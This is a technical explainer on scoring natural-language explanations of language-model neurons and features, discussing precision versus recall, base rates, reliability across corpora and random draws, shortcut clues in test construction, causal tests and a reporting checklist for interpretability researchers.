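Comparing scores requires reading the judge's prompt as well as the name of the test, because the prompt may not match the test's definition. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) define simulation as predicting an activation for each token, but they prompt the judge for one number per text. They describe fuzzing as judging masked tokens, but the tokens in their prompt are marked rather than masked. The same study found that scores also depend on which windows are drawn. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in the test data.

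### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of active windows that fit the name, and precision is the share of windows fitting the name that are active. For the invented neuron, "the word *until*" has perfect recall because every active window contains the word, but low precision because many windows with the word are inactive. "*Until* in a bread recipe" has high precision but low recall. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

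The most common informal test is to show people the top-activating windows and ask how well the name fits. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; also known as *Beyond Top Activations*) points out that this measures only recall. All the windows in the test are active, so it can't detect a name that also fits inactive windows. The name "text", for example, would fit every window. The test also measures recall only for the strongest activations, because the raters never see the weaker ones.

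Adding a few random windows, as OpenAI did, doesn't solve the problem. EleutherAI considers simulation biased towards recall, because even a name as broad as "the word stop" could get a high correlation for its "don't stop" feature. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, work through a similar case. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000" but its name is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score reveals the error only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a share *n* of all excerpts contains it, the chance of that is

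$$1-(1-n)^5\approx 5n$$

which is 0.5% if one excerpt in a thousand does. The name will nearly always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

Puri and colleagues found a real unit with this problem. It responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt", but its name was "belt". Purity was high because the strongly activating windows do contain the word "belt". The error appeared in their clarity test, which measures precision on new text that a language model writes from the name. The researchers compare the unit's activations on this text with its activations on random corpus windows. The sentences written for "belt" didn't activate the unit strongly.

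In the purity formula, "precision" means what this section calls recall, the share of windows above some activation that fit the name. A low purity usually means the neuron also responds to something the name leaves out. Puri and colleagues found many such cases among Choi and colleagues' names for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% of names with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity, and worse on purity.

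### Why rare neurons need a stricter test

Balanced accuracy gives active and inactive windows equal weight, although inactive ones are far more common in the corpus. Suppose a name matches 90% of active windows and 5% of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925, which looks excellent. But if only one window in a thousand is active, a million windows contain 1,000 active ones and 999,000 inactive ones. The name matches 900 of the active windows and 49,950 of the inactive ones, so only 900 of its 50,850 matches, about 1.8%, are active.

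In general, for a base rate π, a recall *r* and a false acceptance rate *f*,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The same name gives very different results at different base rates:

| Active windows | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correlation of the name with activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.925 | 94.7% | 0.85 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.925 | 66.7% | 0.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.925 | 15.4% | 0.36 |
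| 1 in 1,000 | 0.925 | 1.8% | 0.12 |

The first row gives the result expected from a test with equal numbers of active and inactive windows. The name could wrongly match no more than about 0.09% of inactive windows if it is to reach 50% precision at a base rate of one in a thousand. Demonstrating this with random windows would take more than 3,000 of them without a mistake.

Some of the mistakes may also be the judge's. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that crowd workers labelling images were wrong 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, a worker with this error rate would wrongly report lizards in about 130 images for every image that has one. A majority vote among three workers still leaves about 46 false reports. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the votes by Bayes' rule. If the prior probability that the concept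 is present is 1%, three yes votes out of three raise it to 75%, but two out of three raise it only to 6%, even though a majority vote would count the concept as present.

They recommend measuring the correlation between labels and activations over all inputs, which falls with the base rate, as the last column of the table shows. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per neuron-name pair, so they sampled mainly the images that activate the neuron and that a cheap image-recognition model had matched to the name. They weighted each sampled image by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its chance of selection under uniform sampling and *q* is its actual chance, so that the estimate still describes the whole data set. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling and, together with the better treatment of votes, reduced the cost of their whole study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

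Their experiments concern image models, but the weighting also works for text, using the banded samples and the tally from the recording pass. If the researcher reads 300 inactive windows out of 999,000, each stands for 3,330. One wrongly accepted window among them would outweigh all 1,000 active windows in the corpus, so the estimate of precision would be extremely noisy. She can reduce the noise by searching the corpus, by keyword or text embedding, for windows that appear to fit the name and checking how many activate the neuron.

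### Choosing test sentences from the name

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's names this way. They drew 300 neurons at random from those with a score of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each name and put each one into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the name covers it. They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and excluded the rest.

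The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. Names paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the names do contain information. But about a third of the text they covered did not activate the neurons, and they covered only half of the text that did. One neuron named "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, named for colours, activated on "violet" and "pink" and in a sentence about opening a bakery, but not on "magenta".

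Within this group, OpenAI's score did not predict which names were accurate, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with F1. The researchers also counted any activation above zero as active. This makes precision lenient, because even a very weak response counts as a success, and recall strict, because the name also has to cover weak activations that OpenAI never meant it to explain.

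Some of the errors come from wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's names contain the phrase "related to", and many have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It isn't clear whether that example covers question marks, so two judges could reasonably score it differently. Huang and colleagues suggest that a more formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. Researchers who use ordinary language can avoid much of the ambiguity by adding a borderline case and saying whether it counts.

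They also tested whether several neurons together predict a concept better than one does, by training a small classifier on their activations. With 16 neurons that had similar names, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Similarly, 30 random units of BERT could predict parts of speech. A group of neurons can therefore predict a concept well even if none of their names mentions it.

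### Whether the model uses the neuron that way

All the tests so far compare a name with the neuron's activations. Even a perfect score can't show what the neuron does to the model's output, because two neurons with identical activations can have different output vectors. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word, or help it count sentences.

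Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effect on output by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", recorded a neuron's activation, and inserted that value while the model processed the prompt about 2023. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to "2001". They did the same for groups of neurons on tasks about numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. These concepts cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's neuron names.

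The researchers selected the neurons in three ways: by how well OpenAI's names scored for the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed it in the test inputs, and at random. Neurons selected by activation changed the answers far more often than the others. Neurons selected by name did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they were somewhat better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. They found no task in which changing one neuron was enough.

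A neuron can contribute to a behaviour without controlling it, so the last result doesn't necessarily count against the names. But selecting neurons by activation found groups in these layers that have a strong effect, and the names were little help in finding them.

More recent work suggests that such groups can be small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The parents" leads to "are" or "is". The metric *m* is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. The researchers rank neurons by an estimate of their effect on *m*, keep the top ones, and fix all the others at their average activations. The faithfulness of the selected neurons is

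$$\frac{m(\text{selected neurons})-m(\text{none})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{none})}$$

where "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If *m* is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.2 for none and 3.9 for the selected neurons, faithfulness is 0.97. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results. This shows which neurons matter for agreement, not whether their names are right. A researcher could follow it by checking whether those names mention number or grammar at all.

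OpenAI had also proposed a causal version of its score. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, relative to replacing them with the neuron's average:

$$1-\frac{\text{change with simulated activations}}{\text{change with average activation}}$$

If the two changes are 0.002 and 0.010, the score is 0.8. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. The causal score gives more weight to the tokens where the neuron affects the output. Like correlation, though, it doesn't show what the effect is, so a good score can't distinguish the capital-letter neuron from the sentence counter.

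### Names based on outputs and weights

Researchers can instead name a unit for its effect. Paulo and colleagues describe a sparse-autoencoder feature in a late layer of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it is hard to summarise, and its detection score is only 0.6, but its effect on the output is simple. They score such names by generating text with and without a change to the feature, and measuring how much more likely a language model finds the name *z* after reading the changed text:

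$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid \text{changed text})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

A difference of 3 means the name has become about 20 times as likely. A strong enough change can make the model repeat one word, and that repetition is easy to name but is weak evidence of the feature's normal role. Scores are therefore comparable only between changes that shift the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

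*FADE* contains a similar test, called faithfulness, though it isn't the measure of the same name used for circuits. Puri and colleagues multiply a neuron's activations by several factors, some of them negative, and have a judge decide how often the model's text contains the named concept. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is the share with the neuron set to zero and *R*<sub>max</sub> the highest share for any factor, the score is

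$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1-R_0}$$

or zero if no factor raises the share. If the concept appears in 5% of texts with the neuron at zero and in 24% with the best factor, the score is 0.2. Because the formula takes the best of several factors, chance alone will often produce a small positive score. A researcher could find out how large by running the same test with names that belong to other neurons.

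Reading the neuron's weights requires no generated text. Multiplying the output vector *w*<sub>out</sub> by the model's unembedding matrix *U*, which turns the residual stream into a score for every token, gives

$$z=w_{\text{out}}U$$

The highest entries of *z* are the tokens that a positive activation promotes most directly, and the lowest are those it suppresses. A negative activation reverses the two. The list can identify a neuron that promotes "number", but for a polysemantic neuron it can be a mixture.

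Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split such a mixture into "channels". They noticed that neurons known to promote a single concept have a few extreme entries in *z*, a property measured by kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, looks for a direction *v* close to the neuron's weight vector *w* whose entries are more extreme, by minimising

$$-\lambda\log(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU))+1-\cos(w,v)$$

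The first term favours directions that strongly affect only a few tokens, and the rest penalises directions unlike *w*. After finding one channel, ROTATE masks its main tokens and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. ROTATE can also be applied to the gate weights to show what activates the neuron.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the gate channels on 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model wrote 40 sentences that matched a channel's description and 40 that didn't. The matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. The same was true for 33% to 49% of sparse-autoencoder features chosen for their similarity to the neuron's weights, and for 17% to 25% of a random baseline. Descriptions of whole neurons that combined the channels also won direct comparisons two to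 three times as often as the alternatives, which were Choi and colleagues' names and descriptions from a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) that combines top-activating text with the promoted tokens.

The corpus is still needed despite these results. ROTATE finds the channels from the weights alone, but the language model that describes them also reads top-activating examples from the Pile. The researchers chose layers in which the weights line up well with the vocabulary, and the advantage was generally smaller in the early layer they tested. The projection also covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so *z* leaves out effects through later layers, which may be most of an early-layer neuron's effect.

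For the "until" neuron, the projection might put "golden", "tender" and "smooth" at the top. The researcher could fix the neuron at its average activation in held-out windows such as "bake until" and check whether these words become less likely. If they do, she can add the effect to the entry as a second name, so that it reads "active on 'until' after an imperative verb, promotes words for a finished state". If nothing changes, other neurons may be producing the same effect, and the entry should give only the first name.

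## How the scores themselves mislead

A detection score depends on which windows the judge reads and how the researcher prepared them, as well as on the name. Repeating the test with other windows can give a very different score, and a judge can pass some tests without the name. Most of the evidence comes from sparse-autoencoder features, and the rest comes from a reanalysis of OpenAI's data on GPT-2 XL neurons.

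### Repeating the test

To find out how much scores change, van der Ben and colleagues scored autoencoder features of two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and varied one part of the procedure at a time:

- the corpus: 10,000 windows of 32 tokens each from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code
- the draw: five random selections of ten windows from a feature's 100 most activating ones
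- the naming model: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original name or one of three paraphrases

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

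The "within" part measures how much a feature's score varies when the procedure changes. Suppose three names score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on one corpus. If they get the same scores on a second corpus, the ICC is 1. If they get 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 instead, the average is still 0.5, but the scores no longer show which name is best. The ICC is then zero or, as researchers usually estimate it, negative.

| What changes (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
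|---|---|---|---|---|
| corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| naming model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores change little when a name is reworded, as they should, but they change a lot when the corpus changes. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for simulation on Pythia is 0.028, so a feature's score on one corpus is almost no guide to its score on another. By a common rule of thumb, ICC values below 0.5 are poor and values from 0.75 are good. The averages don't show this problem, since mean detection scores on Pythia were between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora.

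The lists of best-scoring features also changed. For each pair of conditions, van der Ben and colleagues divided the overlap between the two top tens by the overlap expected by chance. For simulation across corpora, the result was 0.68 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, where 1 is chance. They also give 0.68 for the Pile and C4 alone, on both models, but in their table it is Pythia's average over all pairs of corpora. The ratio is rough in any case, because two random top tens from about 190 features share half a feature on average, and one more match would change the result a lot.

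The results for different draws have another problem. If each draw were an independent random sample for every feature, the average over about 240 features would barely change from one draw to the next. Instead, the mean simulation scores were:

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

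The two models have nearly the same pattern, so each draw must have had something in common across all features. Perhaps the same random seed picked the same places in every ranking. The ICC for draws counts such shared shifts as noise, so it makes individual scores look less reliable than they are. But the rankings also changed between draws, which a shift that moves all features equally wouldn't cause. The overlap between the top tens was close to chance, at 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus.

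Feature 2208 of Pythia shows how little a name may affect its score. All five draws led to nearly the same name, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 each time, partly because the test was small. With yes-or-no answers on ten active and ten inactive windows, the score can change only in steps of 0.05.

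Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every change, including a paraphrase. But their mean fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above guessing, so there were few real differences between features to measure. Paulo and colleagues got much higher fuzzing scores on other features, so the problem may be in Van der Ben and colleagues' version of the test.

When scores vary randomly between draws, averaging helps. The reliability of an average over *m* draws is

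$$\frac{m\cdot\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

For detection on Pythia, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between draws is 0.178, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend at least repeating the test over several draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. In the table for simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 50% of the variance, the corpus for 38% and the type of autoencoder for only 2%. The running text gives somewhat different percentages, but in the same order. The type still matters, since mean simulation scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three types, about as widely as across the four corpora. But if one paper reports higher scores for features than another does for neurons,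 the difference could easily come from the tests.

### Real differences between corpora

A low ICC across corpora can reflect real differences between the corpora rather than measurement error. As van der Ben and colleagues point out, a feature that scores well on the Pile and badly on code may respond to something that code lacks. Feature 7223 of Pythia got names about bacteria and disease on the three corpora of mostly ordinary prose, and a name about computer viruses on code. All four names had simulation scores of at least 0.69. The feature may respond to infection in a broad sense, with each corpus showing only part of that range, as with the BERT unit whose pattern changed with the corpus.

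Their argument for noise is that reliability is still poor between the Pile and C4, which they treat as general web text. This is only partly convincing because most of the Pile, unlike C4, doesn't come from Common Crawl. Their samples were also small, at 320,000 tokens per corpus. Of the 258 Pythia features active in the Pile sample, 115 had fewer than ten activating windows.

Splitting one corpus at random into two halves would be a better control. Both halves have the same mix of genres, so any change in a name's score between them is noise. If scores typically differ by 0.10 between two halves of the Pile and by 0.25 between the Pile and code, the larger gap is evidence of a real difference between the domains.

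A feature's score can also stay similar across corpora while its name changes. Simulation scores for feature 63699 of Apertus stayed between 0.68 and 0.82 on the four corpora, but the names were about headings and titles, physical properties of objects, attributed statements, and assembly code. Each name was scored only on the corpus it came from. Researchers should therefore also score each name on the other corpora, where a name that fits only one kind of text would probably score poorly.

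Comparing the names by text embedding wouldn't have revealed the problem, because in general this measure hardly distinguishes related names from unrelated ones. The four names for feature 63699 have an average similarity of 0.836, close to the 0.841 average for names that two models wrote for the same Apertus feature from the same windows. Van der Ben and colleagues take such high values as evidence that scores can change while names stay the same. That is clearly true for feature 2208, but high similarity is generally weak evidence for it.

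### Passing the test without the name

In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen looked for ways that the construction of a test can give away the right answer. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing runs for features of GPT-2 Small. The activating windows are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the peak is on the ninth token, the centre. The program marks the strongly active tokens in these windows, so the ninth is nearly always marked. In the non-activating windows it picks tokens at random, but it restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places, which hardly ever include the ninth token.

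Chen tried a rule that ignores the name and the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Over 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Counting the marks works almost as well (0.969) because non-activating windows average 3.6 marks and activating ones average 1.9.

The most that any rule can gain from the marks alone is

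$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12(1+D)$$

where *D* measures how much the patterns of marks differ between active and inactive windows. It is 0 if every pattern is equally common in both and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. If *D* is 0, every rule of this kind is right half the time.

The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version was in use. If the marks in inactive windows were in random places, about 21% of these windows would have one on the ninth token (3.6 of 17). The rule's balanced accuracy would fall to 0.880, and it would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The counting rule is stronger evidence because it doesn't use the marks' positions.

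Moving the peak away from the centre isn't enough. Neuronpedia's newer runs for 12 Gemma features use 127-token windows in which the peak can be anywhere. The centre rule gets only 0.552 on these, but counting the marks gets 0.981, while the language models get 0.794. In the version of the Delphi library that Chen examined, every inactive window has a mark at one fixed position, but only 4.3% of active windows do. A rule based on that position gets 0.978. This version also reused random seeds, so the naming model had already read ten of the 50 test examples for each feature.

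OpenAI's data on MLP neurons contain a different clue, the order of the excerpts. For each neuron in GPT-2 XL, the files list the five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. On a sample of 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for all others. The mean correlation with the real activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the names, and the rule did better on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of this rule only after seeing the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used the clue.

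The rule succeeds because a correlation over all tokens rewards knowing which excerpts are active, even without knowing which tokens are. Suppose one excerpt has the activations 0, 6, 0 and another has 0, 0, 0. Predicting 1 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.45, although the prediction doesn't pick out a token. Chen separates the two kinds of success:

$$r=r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-P)}+r_b\sqrt{BP}$$

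Here *r*<sub>w</sub> is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's mean, and *r*<sub>b</sub> is the correlation between the excerpts' means. *B* is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between excerpts, and *P* is the same share for the predictions. In the example, the predictions don't vary within an excerpt, so *P* is 1 and the first term disappears. With *r*<sub>b</sub> = 1 and *B* = 0.2, the whole score of √0.2, or 0.45, comes from the second term. The within-excerpt correlation, *r*<sub>w</sub>, is the better measure of whether a name identifies the right tokens, and it averaged 0.143 for GPT-4.

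### Whether the clues change the ranking

A clue in the data does not prove that the judges used it or that they ranked the names wrongly. Chen checked the fuzzing items in which the centre clue pointed to the wrong answer, only 16 per model, and the language models mostly answered correctly. However, the models scored somewhat better on features for which counting marks worked well, so they may have used the number of marks.

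Chen also scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model, on Neuronpedia's windows and on new ones without the position clue. The mean simulation score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the features kept roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In a test specified in advance, Chen found no evidence that the clue reorders features, but with only one judge and 49 features, the test can't rule out smaller changes. Removing the clue may not explain the whole drop in the mean, because the new windows were also longer and more of them were random text.

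Judges trained on such windows are a greater concern. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's windows scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without names scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Others who train their own scoring models, as Choi and colleagues did, could run the same control.

The remedies are fairly simple:

- Cut each window so that the peak falls at a random position. On Chen's new windows, predicting activity at the best single position gave a correlation of only 0.015. Joining several centred windows into one passage doesn't work, because predicting activity at the centre of each piece still gave 0.496.
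- For fuzzing, give each inactive window the mark positions of a randomly chosen active window of the same length. Chen shows mathematically that this removes the clue, but did not build such a test.
- Shuffle the names among the units and score them again. A judge that relies on clues keeps its score with the wrong names. Jev's fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.194 to 0.019.
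- Report the score of the best name-free rule on the same windows.

### Damaged names and random models

Even with clean windows, the scoring formula may be a poor choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* includes sanity checks that damage a correct name in a known way and test whether the score falls. For example, suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of a million windows and the correct name fits exactly those. A check could broaden the name so that it also fits 1,000 inactive windows, or narrow it so that it fits only 500 of the active ones.

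| Name | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| too broad | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| too narrow | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Recall does not penalize the name for being too broad, and balanced accuracy barely does, even though half the windows that fit it are inactive. F1 and correlation, computed over the whole corpus, detect both kinds of damage.

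Another control is to repeat the procedure on a model with random weights. Chen cites Heap and colleagues (2026), who found that even autoencoders for such models score well on automated metrics. Every token has its own vector even in an untrained model, so a unit that happens to react to the vector for "until" can be named accurately. A high score for that name is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. Random directions in BERT also had coherent top sentences. To claim that training produced a neuron's meaning, a researcher should show that trained neurons score clearly higher than random ones on the same corpus.

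It is also better to measure a random baseline's score than to assume it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a language model to sort transcoder features into groups. A naming model then named each group from descriptions of its members, and a judge who read the name had to find the one member of the group among ten feature descriptions. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time, but the judge succeeded 22.1% of the time with the names of randomly formed groups, probably because the naming model had already read the description the judge was looking for. Groups made by people scored 66.6%, so the test does measure something, but the baseline for comparison is about 22%, not 10%.

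### Agreement among naming models

Another way to check a name is to ask several models and see whether they agree. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, did this for 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 9B, with names from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their program splits each name into phrases and clusters the phrases by meaning. Each model's phrases have a total weight of 1. If cluster *k* contains phrases from *n*<sub>k</sub> of the three models, with a total weight of *W*<sub>k</sub>, the agreement score is

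$$\frac13\sum_k\frac{n_k-1}{2}\,W_k$$

A phrase that only one model uses adds nothing, and a phrase shared by two models counts half as much as one shared by all three.

Suppose three models read only the top-activating windows of the invented "until" neuron. One answers "cooking instructions" and "the word *until*", another answers "recipes", and the third answers "steps in cooking". The cooking phrases come from all three models and have a total weight of ½ + 1 + 1 = 2.5, so the agreement score is 2.5/3, or 0.83. But the models agree on the wrong name, and the only useful phrase, "the word *until*", doesn't count toward the score.

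If each model had an independent 20% chance of this mistake, all three would make it less than 1% of the time. But if the windows cause the mistake, all three will probably make it together. Language models also learn from much the same text, which can give them the same biases. Agreement would be stronger evidence if each model read windows from a different part of the corpus, along with matched contrast windows.

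Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared bias, so they combine it with detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. However, Llama 3.1 70B, which judged detection and fuzzing, had also written one of the three names. In their evaluation, a rule that used default thresholds instead of human judgment classified 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as "well explained". The threshold for the average score was only 0.35, below the 0.5 they give for guessing, so a stricter rule might have done better. The correct answers were also one author's judgments, made after reading a language model's reasons for its own labels.

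Agreement among the models can also influence human readers. One of three experts in the study read the models' shared phrases before looking at the windows. For one feature, the phrase was "missing", and the expert found few matches and rejected the names. The expert then looked more closely, noticed wordings such as "citation omitted", and accepted the names. Kim and colleagues attribute three such reversals to reading the phrases first and recommend starting with the windows.

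Some errors don't show up in any single unit's windows. Another expert found one feature that is active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", and a second that is active on "state". The first seems to cover every "sta" word except "state". Each name looked accurate on its own, and the expert noticed the exception only after comparing the two features.

### What to report with a name

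Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist for autoencoder features that covers the corpus, the choice of examples, the number of draws, the naming model and a measure of stability. For a neuron's name, a report should state:

- the model, layer and neuron number, the point where the researcher recorded the activation, and whether the name is for positive or negative activations
- the corpus, its size in tokens and its mix of genres, with the lengths of the segments and windows
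- the number of top-activating windows, the range of activations they cover, and how the researcher removed duplicates
- the type and number of contrast windows, and the activation that counts as low
- the threshold for an active window and the neuron's base rate at that threshold
- who wrote the name, or which version of which model, with the prompt and the number of drafts
- the source of the held-out windows, the numbers of active and inactive ones, and the position of the peak within them
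- the exact formula for the score, and the judge's version and prompt
- the scores of shuffled names and of the best name-free rule on the same windows
- the range of scores over repeated draws, and the score of the same name on at least one other kind of text
- active windows that the name doesn't fit, and inactive ones that it does
- any test of the neuron's effect on the model's output, or a statement that there was none
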